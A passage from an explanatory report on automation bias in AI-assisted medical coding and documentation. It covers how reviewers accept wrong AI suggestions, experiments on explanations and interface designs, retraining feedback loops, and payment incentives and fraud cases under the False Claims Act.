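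The five-out-of-six result is encouraging, but it is based on one error, and the physicians had written up the same patient shortly before. A doctor at the end of a shift, or a coder who never met the patient, is less likely to notice a fabricated splint. The researchers also found six omissions in the drafts. The physicians' own notes had left out the same items 58% of the time, so many of the omissions may have been unimportant. The audit did not cover whether the physicians restored these items when editing the drafts.

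Reviewers generally find it harder to spot missing text than wrong text, because nothing on the page prompts them to look for it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, makes this point about AI-drafted notes. It also cites a study of older speech-recognition software in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Careful review can work, but a language model's mistakes may be harder to spot because they tend to read smoothly, whereas a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd.

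*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies and found that documentation improved when clinicians worked with language models, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving when combined. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that checking AI-drafted replies to patients can take up the time that drafting saves, because errors and unnecessary details mean more editing for physicians.

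### Evidence that experts resist wrong advice

Some researchers think experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that much of the evidence comes from online workers doing tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers benefit from finishing quickly. The studies in this survey found much weaker bias, or none, when experts did a task from their own work.

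This criticism is fair, and Levy's results partly support it, since the clinicians corrected most wrong labels. But the radiologists in the mammogram study were also experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Expertise seems to reduce the bias without removing it. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found inconsistent effects of experience.

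Very low rates of harm are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial by the model's own developers, pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. That percentage is of all observations, including the many where the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 10% of observations, pathologists adopted one in fifty of its errors, which would be excellent. If it was wrong in 1%, they adopted one in five, which is no better than Levy's clinicians did with wrong labels.

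#### When reviewers reject good advice

Telling reviewers to be suspicious can also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably an odds ratio), while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved alone. Someone who ignored all the advice would avoid that loss but give up a very large gain.

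At the Kaohsiung hospital, the best model would suggest about eleven codes for a note with twelve correct ones, and nine of its suggestions would be right.

| What the reviewer does | Wrong codes recorded | Correct codes recorded | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 2 | 9 of 12 | 78% |
| Rejects both wrong codes and one correct code | 0 | 8 of 12 | 80% |
| Rejects both wrong codes and two correct codes | 0 | 7 of 12 | 74% |

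A reviewer who catches every wrong suggestion but also rejects two correct ones can score lower on F1 than one who accepts the whole list unread. F1 gives equal weight to wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected codes, whereas an auditor looking for unsupported codes would consider the wrongly accepted ones more serious. Still, a reviewer who becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling correct codes from wrong ones may not improve the record.

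The Seoul experiment may show the same drawback. Independent physicians rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for completeness (4.34 against 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). The physicians who edited the drafts had shortened them and may have cut useful details along with the clutter. But the difference was small, and it was no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case.

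### How accepted errors return as training data

Coding models learn from recorded codes. When reviewers work with suggestions, the codes they record are partly the model's output, so a hospital that later trains a new model on those codes will teach it some of the old model's mistakes. Levy and colleagues warn that this loop could make models more confident in their errors. They did not retrain a model to test this, but their figures show when it is likely to happen.

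If a model wrongly suggests a code in 100 similar notes and reviewers accept it in 17 of them, a new model that learns their behaviour perfectly will give the code a probability of 17% in such notes. With a threshold of 50%, the new model will no longer suggest the code, so the reviewers' rejections will have corrected the error.

Reviewers accept some errors more often than others. About 14 people saw "persistence" suggested for a cough, and ten of them (about 70%) accepted it. A model trained on their decisions would keep making this suggestion. Retraining therefore removes the errors that reviewers easily recognize and preserves those that most reviewers accept. After a few rounds, the model might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be unusually convincing.

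Omissions are harder to correct because there is no suggestion for anyone to reject. When a reviewer doesn't add a missing code, the record looks the same as if the patient never had the condition. Levy's control group marked 64% of the compound terms that the system hadn't suggested, while the group with boxes marked 31%. A model trained on the control group's work could suggest these terms at a threshold of 50%, but one trained on the second group's work would leave them out, so reviewers using it would get no suggestion for them either.

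Testing the new model on the same records would hide the problem, because the model would be marked wrong for coding a condition that the coders overlooked. The Kaohsiung hospital's records from late 2024, most of which coders completed with AI suggestions, would therefore be poor data for training or testing.

Hospitals can limit the effects of automation bias by storing each suggestion alongside the reviewer's decision, so that developers can tell an accepted suggestion from a code that a person added unprompted. Hospitals can also have coders code a random sample of records without seeing suggestions. This takes extra time, but it gives developers codes that the old model has not influenced. Those codes will still reflect the coders' own mistakes and habits.

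## Whether explanations and interface changes reduce over-reliance

Highlights could reduce over-reliance by making codes quicker to check. A coder with no time to search a long record for signs of pneumonia can still read one highlighted sentence and notice the words "no sign of pneumonia". But highlights could also make wrong suggestions more persuasive, because a code with a supporting phrase looks as though somebody has already checked it.

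Experiments have found both effects. None of them involved medical codes, and the results seem to depend on how clearly the explanation exposes an error.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. They describe this choice in words, but a simple inequality expresses the idea. A reviewer checks a suggestion if

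$$q \cdot d \cdot B > c$$

where $q$ is how likely the reviewer thinks the suggestion is to be wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, $B$ is the value of catching it and $c$ is the effort of checking.

Suppose a coder thinks one suggested code in five is wrong, expects a check to reveal 80% of errors, and would spend up to ten minutes to catch one. A check is then worth up to 96 seconds (0.2 × 0.8 × 600). If finding the right passage takes two minutes, the coder won't check. If a highlight cuts this to 20 seconds, the coder will. However, the highlighted phrase may look so convincing that the coder puts the chance of an error at 3%. A check is then worth about 14 seconds, less than the 20 it takes, so the coder accepts the code without checking. Both predictions can therefore be right, since a highlight can lower the perceived chance of an error ($q$) as well as the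 time a check takes ($c$).

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help in mazes of any size, presumably because following them was nearly as much work as solving the maze. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong suggestion. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead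 of one cent, which fits the idea that they were weighing effort against reward.

If this carries over to coding, highlights should help most in long hospital records and least in short clinic notes that a coder can read in half a minute. Highlighting evidence in the note itself should also work better than quoting it in a side panel, unless one click on the quotation opens the passage.

Explanations were unusually likely to help in the mazes, though, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. If a coding system highlights "type 2 diabetes" in a sentence about the patient's mother, the highlight doesn't show that the suggested code is wrong.

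### Clinicians shown deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known clinical experiment in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). Each judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, six with it, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

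Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
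|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models, even though the researchers had made the maps highlight areas unrelated to the disease and expected clinicians to notice. But clinicians were slightly more accurate with the maps for both kinds of model, so the maps did not make the wrong predictions more persuasive either.

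Malcom and Smith's article for the researchers' university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives an example that may explain why the explanations failed. When the model relied on age, the heat map marked areas of low bone density. A clinician had to recognize that the coloured area showed low bone density, and then realize that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia.

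In coding, the equivalent would be a pneumonia suggestion with only "82-year-old" highlighted. A reviewer can see at once that those words don't support the code, so reviewers would probably handle irrelevant text highlights better than the *JAMA* result suggests. The result is less informative about highlights that look relevant, such as a disease name from the history section, because the heat maps marked plainly irrelevant areas.

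Later studies of heat maps have had conflicting results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant.

By contrast, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that heat maps helped experts with visual inspection tasks. The results may differ because an inspector can check the marked spot for a defect, whereas a mark on an X-ray is seldom enough to make a diagnosis.

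### Experiments with highlighted text

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested highlights that people could read. They recruited 1,626 online workers either to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was coloured highlights on the words or sentence that supported the answer for the reviews, and a short written argument for the logic questions.

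On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for that answer reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement over confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. The averages hide these opposite effects. When an AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in people's accuracy on its correct answers cancels a loss of about five points on its wrong ones. Explanations in a coding tool could likewise increase commission errors without changing overall accuracy.

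On the book reviews, highlights instead made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them. The highlights cut the time people needed to check an answer from about 62 seconds to 47. They also helped people recognize correct answers, but tended to convince them that wrong answers were right.

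Explanations did help in some studies. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of people reading radiology reports, explanations reduced errors even when the AI's recommendation was wrong, apparently because they prompted readers to question their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes a clinical experiment in which explanations improved performance across correct and incorrect recommendations. But the review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring.

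Some positive results provide no evidence about over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so participants could not make an error by following it.

Bansal's participants had an easier job than coders. They needed only about 17 seconds for a review, could see all of it, and learned after each answer whether they were right. A coder may have to look for contrary evidence in another document and usually gets no feedback. Fok and Weld's argument about verification implies that a coder may be able to read a highlight without being able to use it to verify the code. These experiments measured whether people accepted wrong answers, but a coder must also find codes that the system left out.

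### Other ways to present suggestions

Developers can also change when suggestions appear, which ones the reviewer sees and what the reviewer must do to accept them. The table gives the rough time each change would take for a note with eleven suggestions, about the number that the best model at the Kaohsiung hospital would produce. Most of these times are estimates, because researchers have seldom measured them in coding.

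| Change | Extra time per note | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing suggestions | Most of the time needed to code unaided | The reviewer enters a hasty first answer |
| Wait 30 seconds | 30 seconds, or 5.5 minutes if the wait applies to each code | The reviewer does something else while waiting |
| Show suggestions on request | Almost none | Unsure reviewers ask, then follow bad advice |
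| Show confidence | Almost none | Reviewers ignore it, or it is inaccurate at a new hospital |
| Withhold uncertain suggestions | Time to search for the hidden codes | The reviewer assumes no code is needed |
| Show evidence for and against | A second passage to read for each code | The system misses the contrary evidence |
| Highlight without naming a code | A search for each code | The reviewer neglects text without highlights |
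| Require a reason for acceptance | Nearly 4 minutes, at 20 seconds per code | The reviewer enters stock phrases |

#### Deciding first, waiting and asking for advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before they followed advice. Participants either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

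| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | The three designs that encouraged thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | No suggestion to follow | 64% | 48% |

The designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Because a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, the figures imply that people's accuracy when the AI was correct fell from about 72% to 67%. They had become less willing to follow its advice even when it was right.

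Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which results were better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. This finding gives no reason to assume that separate steps are better, though a hand-off isn't quite the same as deciding first.

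In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 experiment, people were more likely to follow AI advice they had asked for than advice that appeared automatically, whether or not it was correct. They seem to have asked mostly when they were unsure, and so least able to judge the advice. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but made more of their own, and overall performance did not change significantly.

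Requiring coders to choose every code before seeing the model's suggestions would remove most of the time saving, because they would have to code the whole case unaided and then compare their list with the model's. Asking for only the main diagnosis first would take less time. It might also reduce omissions, because the coder would read at least part of the note before any highlights drew attention elsewhere, but that benefit is untested.

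#### Showing confidence

Confidence scores could help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Bansal and colleagues first calibrated the AI's scores. In each set of 50 reviews they used, the half with the lowest confidence contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes, so someone who carefully checked only that half could have caught nearly all of them.

It's less clear that people use confidence this way. Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw suggestions without confidence, so their results can't show how much displaying it helped. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding confidence to an explanation made no significant difference, and the clinicians in Levy's study paid little attention to confidence flags. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that people relied more on the AI's advice when they saw its rating of how similar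 two faces were, but this didn't help them detect its mistakes.

Showing confidence scores is still worth trying because they are easy to add, although a high score on a wrong code could do more harm than no score. A general warning about AI error may be another easy option. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

#### Withholding uncertain suggestions

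In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the experiment on hidden predictions mentioned earlier, Jabbour and several of the same colleagues asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. For conditions where the AI was likely to mislead them, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

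Clinicians also left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, even though the screen stated that the model "defers to you" and they had to confirm that a hidden prediction might go either way before they could continue. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

Real systems would probably do worse. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A coding tool would have to hide predictions based only on its own confidence, so it would hide more correct ones and show some wrong ones.

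Most coding classifiers already withhold uncertain suggestions by showing only codes above a threshold, usually without indicating what they left out. Suppose a tool hides the three least certain of its eleven suggestions, including both wrong ones and one correct one. In Levy's experiment, people accepted about 17% of wrong labels, so hiding the two wrong codes would prevent about 0.34 errors per note. People recorded nearly every correct suggestion but found only 58% of the phrases that had no suggestion, so hiding the correct code would lose about 0.41 codes per note. If Levy's figures applied here, even this fairly good filter would lose slightly more correct codes than the number of wrong ones it prevented.

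A better design might list the uncertain conditions separately and ask the reviewer to decide on each one. This would save less time, but the reviewer would at least know which conditions to check.

#### Showing evidence for and against

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the words that supported the opposite answer. In their pilot study, this made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions but helped them less when the AI was right. In the main study, it was no better or worse overall than highlighting one side.

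The researchers then showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. As they had hoped, people agreed with the uncertain suggestions less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. For example, a coder who rejects J18.9 (unspecified pneumonia) must still decide whether to record another kind of pneumonia or none.

Contrary evidence could be particularly useful in coding because it often consists of a few words, such as "no recurrence" beside a cancer diagnosis. But AttInGrad doesn't distinguish it from supporting evidence. Developers could ask a language model to look for contrary passages, but if it found none, a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the record contained none.

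More evidence also means more reading. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, reports that in some studies explanations slowed users and increased their mental effort, particularly when they saw several types at once. It would be sensible to show both sides only for the main diagnosis and other doubtful codes.

#### Highlighting without a code

A system could mark "hyponatremia" in a note and leave the reviewer to choose the code. The reviewer would have no wrong suggestion to accept, and the marks would still help them find relevant text. Nobody seems to have tested this with medical codes.

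The extra time would depend on how good the search tool is. In Levy's study, clinicians took a median of three seconds longer to choose a label without recommendations, which would add about half a minute for eleven codes. Searching for ICD codes could take considerably longer, because the reviewer must also get the site, cause and other details right.

This design would probably do little to reduce omissions, because marks would still draw attention away from unmarked text. A mark on the mother's diabetes would also still suggest there was something to code.

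#### Requiring a reason

Buçinca and colleagues mention that doctors already try to avoid diagnostic errors by using checklists, pausing and explicitly ruling out an alternative. Asking a reviewer to justify each accepted code would apply the same idea, but direct evidence that it reduces over-reliance is lacking.

Reviewers who had to type a reason eleven times per note might enter anything that let them continue, as many Norwegian doctors did when they answered coding queries with "OK". The requirement could also discourage reviewers from accepting correct codes if they could reject codes without explanation.

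A more promising version would ask the reviewer to select the sentence that supports the main diagnosis before showing the system's highlight, because a reviewer who could already see the highlight could just click on it. If the two passages differed, the reviewer would have a specific reason to look again.

### What people say about trust and what they do

Many studies ask people whether they trust an AI or find its explanations useful, but the answers are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves decisions. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people rated the AI's help with beer reviews as useful when they saw highlights chosen by a person, with both sides marked when the AI was unsure, compared with 57% when they saw just the AI's confidence. Accuracy was not significantly better with the highlights.

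Buçinca and colleagues found that people who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to follow it when it picked the wrong ingredient, but not significantly more likely to when it picked the right one. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worse with the designs they preferred. A hospital that chose its interface by asking coders which one they liked could therefore end up with the one that led them to accept the most AI errors.

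In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that displayed patients' risks and the factors behind them. The 16 clinicians felt more confident in their decisions and found the work less demanding, but their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians examined the data more actively than junior ones, a difference that asking about trust alone would not have revealed.

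Jackson and colleagues report in their review that clinicians' stated attitudes towards AI influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. But accepting more recommendations helps only when they are right, and clinicians performed worse after incorrect advice in 9 of 10 studies. Only five studies in the review measured attitudes, decisions and performance together.

Explanations don't reliably increase stated trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites an earlier systematic review that found explanations could raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending partly on how clear and relevant they were. Lower trust may be the right response if highlights reveal that a model often relies on irrelevant words. The Taiwanese coders' poor ratings of the one model with highlights therefore don't show whether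 the highlights made them more or less likely to accept a wrong code.

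## Payment incentives, audits and legal responsibility

When a reviewer accepts a wrong code, the hospital may bill for it, the patient's record lists it and a disease register may count it. Whether anyone finds the mistake later depends largely on how it affects payment. Payers tend to look for codes that made them pay too much, while hospitals tend to look for codes that would earn them more.

### What a wrong code can do

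A wrong code can raise a payment, lower it or leave it unchanged. In American hospitals, for example, pneumonia due to *Pseudomonas* (J15.1) normally belongs to a higher-paying group than unspecified pneumonia (J18.9). The hospital loses money if a reviewer misses the bacterium and accepts J18.9, and the insurer overpays if the reviewer accepts J15.1 without supporting evidence.

The danger for the patient is that another doctor later reads the code as an established diagnosis. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, lists patient harm as a possible result of inaccurate AI notes and codes, but gives no count of cases. Norway's rule that doctors describe the diagnosis in their own words offers some protection, because the next doctor can read that description instead of the code.

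Registers are vulnerable because, when a disease is rare, even infrequent errors can make up a large share of the recorded cases. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 100,000 hospital stays, and a tool wrongly suggests its code in 500 (0.5%) of the others. If reviewers accept 17% of these suggestions, as Levy's clinicians did with wrong labels, the register gains 85 false cases. Even if it also contains all 100 true ones, 46% of its cases are false.

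### Why payment favors added diagnoses

The incentive is clearest in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays each private plan a fixed amount per member and pays more for members with more recorded illness. Otherwise plans would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. In simplified form, the yearly payment for one member is

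$$P = B\Bigl(d + \sum_k w_k y_k\Bigr)$$

where $B$ is a base rate, $d$ reflects age and similar facts, $y_k$ is 1 if the plan has submitted a diagnosis for condition $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that condition. No weight is negative, so another diagnosis can raise the payment or leave it alone, but never lower it.

With a base rate of $12,000 and a weight of 0.3, one accepted code earns the plan $3,600 a year. If the patient does not have the condition, the plan still gets the money unless someone catches the error.

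Even accurate codes can lead to overpayment. The government calculates the weights from patients in traditional Medicare, whose doctors have less reason to record every condition. If those doctors record a condition in only half the people who have it, the cost of treating the other half is included in the base rate. A plan that records the condition for everyone who has it receives both the higher base rate and the extra payment for the condition.

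*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, calls the tendency to record more diagnoses "coding intensity". It projects that 2026 risk scores will be about 10% higher for patients in private plans than for similar patients in traditional Medicare. A standard reduction of 5.9% narrows the gap to about 4%, which is still worth $22 billion. The commission attributes the extra diagnoses partly to more complete documentation and partly to fraud, and says the available data often can't separate the causes.

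The plans' advocates dispute the size of the gap. *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance (Buck, 2026), cites an analysis in which leaders of the federal agency that runs Medicare put coding intensity at only 1.5% to 2%. Neither figure measures the effect of AI. Averages also hide large differences between companies. According to MedPAC, eight organizations coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare in 2024, while 16% of members were in plans that coded less than the standard reduction assumes.

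#### Tools that only suggest additions

Some software looks only for diagnoses that could be added. HLTH (2026), an industry events company, describes AI that scans the whole chart after a visit for more billable diagnoses. HLTH also reports that one scribe vendor advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician.

A tool that finds missing codes but not unsupported ones can make the codes more accurate and the total payment less accurate. Suppose a group of records has 60 missing codes and 60 unsupported ones, all worth the same amount, so the errors cancel out in the total payment. The tool finds 40 of the missing codes and highlights good evidence for each. Once those codes are added, the number of errors falls from 120 to 80, but the total payment is too high by the value of 40 codes.

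| | Before the tool | Reviewers accept 40 correct additions | They also accept 5 wrong additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing codes | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Unsupported codes | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| All errors | 120 | 80 | 85 |
| Net surplus of codes | 0 | 40 | 45 |

Reviewers in the middle column made no mistakes, and the total number of errors fell by a third. But the payer now pays for 40 more codes than it should, because nobody looked for codes to remove. Better highlights would not help, because the tool does not show reviewers the 60 unsupported codes already in the records.

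The additions can still be worth making, because hospitals also leave out many conditions they should report, as the Norwegian audit showed. The remedy is to have the tool question existing codes too, and to report how many codes it adds and removes. A buyer who measures only recovered revenue has little reason to ask for this.

### Whether AI documentation has raised coding intensity

GAO reports that coders already widely use tools that suggest codes for them to review. However, most of the recent billing data are about AI scribes, which draft a note from a recording of the visit. A scribe can add diagnoses to the note, and its fuller notes can also justify billing the visit at a higher level of complexity. These levels have their own procedure codes, separate from ICD diagnosis codes, so the data are only indirect evidence about tools that suggest diagnosis codes.

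Two of the main analyses come from organizations with different interests. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI-enabled scribing* examined visit levels at six health systems. Blue Health Intelligence, which belongs to an association of insurers, analyzed claims for hospital stays. HCC Buddy's trade-site article *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* summarizes both. The third analysis, published in *JAMA Network Open* in January 2026, is by the University of California, San Francisco, and studied its own doctors.

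| Source | Finding | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Trilliant Health | Share of high-level visits up about 12 to 20 points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones, 2018–2024 | Analyzes health care markets for a living |
| Blue Health Intelligence | About 20% of a 9% rise in hospital costs per member, from 2023 to 2024, due to coding intensity | Its owners' members pay the bills |
| UCSF | Scribe users billed 5.8% more work and saw 2.8% more patients a week | Earns the extra revenue |

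The insurers' estimate amounts to a cost increase of 1.8 percentage points and covers coding intensity from every cause, not just AI. Trilliant's figures are larger, but some of the rise could have come from changes to American billing rules for office visits. The rules changed in 2021, in the middle of the study period, and made higher billing levels easier to justify.

The San Francisco figures are the easiest to interpret. If doctors billed 5.8% more work for 2.8% more visits, they billed about 2.9% more per visit (1.058/1.028). Roughly half of the gain came from more visits. The other half could reflect longer or more complex visits, better records of the same visits or inflated billing. UCSF acknowledges that the study can't distinguish added services from changed coding, and that the participants were voluntary early adopters at a single health system.

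According to Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, the extra work would bring in $3,044 per doctor a year at Medicare rates. An accompanying editorial by Stanford researchers concluded that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity", because insurers did not deny more claims. That conclusion goes too far, since insurers pay many claims without reading the notes, and a well-documented claim can still overstate what happened.

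#### More complete or unsupported

People who sell or use AI scribes mostly say that doctors used to bill too little. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, a representative of Riverside Health, which uses the Abridge scribe, attributes its higher coding intensity to more complete notes. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, suggests in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that doctors may have under-coded out of caution or because their notes were incomplete. This is plausible, but billing would rise after doctors start using a scribe whether they were under-coding before or are over-coding now.

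Others are more suspicious. Caroline Pearson, who heads an institute that evaluates health technology, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers privately agree that scribes raise coding intensity. She was reporting what people in the industry believe, not a measurement. According to Awesome Capital (2026), University of Minnesota researchers argue that the organization using a scribe may receive most of the extra spending, while patients' care does not necessarily improve.

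The dispute tends to overlook diagnoses that are true and documented but irrelevant to the visit. A scribe may record every condition that comes up in conversation, including mild asthma that a patient mentions during a visit about a sore knee. If the asthma had no bearing on the visit, Medicare's rules for plan payments do not support the code.

To separate these cases, independent reviewers would need to compare the added codes with what happened at the visit. The recording would be the best evidence, but GAO notes that some tools don't store recordings or transcripts. It also notes that there are few independent studies of accuracy, and the one accuracy figure it gives for a coding tool, more than 95%, comes from the developer.

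### What an auditor accepts as support

In Medicare Advantage, the record of a face-to-face visit between the patient and a provider must support each diagnosis. For outpatient visits, the condition must also have required or affected care, treatment or management at that visit. The Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes these requirements.

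A highlighted phrase doesn't meet audit requirements by itself. If a system highlights "type 2 diabetes" in a list of past conditions, the auditor can't tell whether anyone addressed the diabetes at that visit. "Increased metformin for type 2 diabetes" is much better evidence because it records a change in treatment. The auditor must still check the date and author and confirm that the patient was seen in person. A tool that searches the whole chart could easily take the phrase from the wrong visit.

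Developers could make highlights more useful to auditors by showing the author, date and visit type beside each one, and marking the treatment as well as the diagnosis. Most of this information is already in the electronic record.

The Kaiser case shows why the date matters. The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018, Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses it had not submitted, then sent doctors queries urging them to add these to the notes of earlier visits. Some additions came more than a year after the visit, and many were unrelated to it. Kaiser allegedly tied bonuses to the number of diagnoses added.

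Kaiser affiliates agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million to resolve False Claims Act allegations. No court found Kaiser liable, and the company said in a statement that the agreement contains no admission of wrongdoing and concerns historical documentation practices (quoted in Contra Costa Herald, *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations*, 2026).

If the allegations are true, a highlighting system would have found a clear statement of the diagnosis for many of the disputed codes, because doctors had written one on request. Only the time of the entry and the query that led to it would have revealed the problem. Auditors of an AI coding tool should therefore be able to see every prompt the software sent before a doctor changed the note.

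### When a wrong code becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. An honest coding mistake is therefore not fraud, but the hospital must repay any overpayment it identifies. It can break the same law by knowingly keeping the money. Courts can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

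AI tools can make recklessness easier to prove. If a hospital's own checks show that 30% of the tool's suggestions for one high-paying code are wrong, and the hospital changes nothing, it would struggle to call the next thousand wrong claims honest mistakes. The highlights would be a weak defense, because they don't show that a reviewer read the highlighted text.

Software can also be used to commit fraud. The Justice Department's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M* describes allegations that a company treating wounds in nursing homes programmed its record and billing software always to bill Medicare for a better-paid surgical procedure, regardless of which procedure the doctor had performed. The software allegedly created false notes to match the bills. The November 2025 settlement also covered claims about unnecessary procedures, and again involved no finding of liability.

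A phrase highlighted in one of those notes would have fully supported the code. The doctors could have known the phrase was false because they had treated the patient, but that might not have been enough for them to correct it. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and HHS Cracking Down on Alleged Wound Care Fraud* (2026), a law firm's account, adds that the software's built-in features allegedly restricted doctors' clinical decisions and kept their documentation to a minimum. The Justice Department's earlier *United States Files False Claims Act Complaint Against Vohra Wound Physicians* alleged that the company's training left out relevant Medicare rules.

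Both cases show how the law treats organizations accused of designing a process to produce false codes. Neither centered on unintended errors from a machine-learning model, so they leave open how much checking a court would expect of a hospital that bought a flawed tool in good faith.

### American rules for the software

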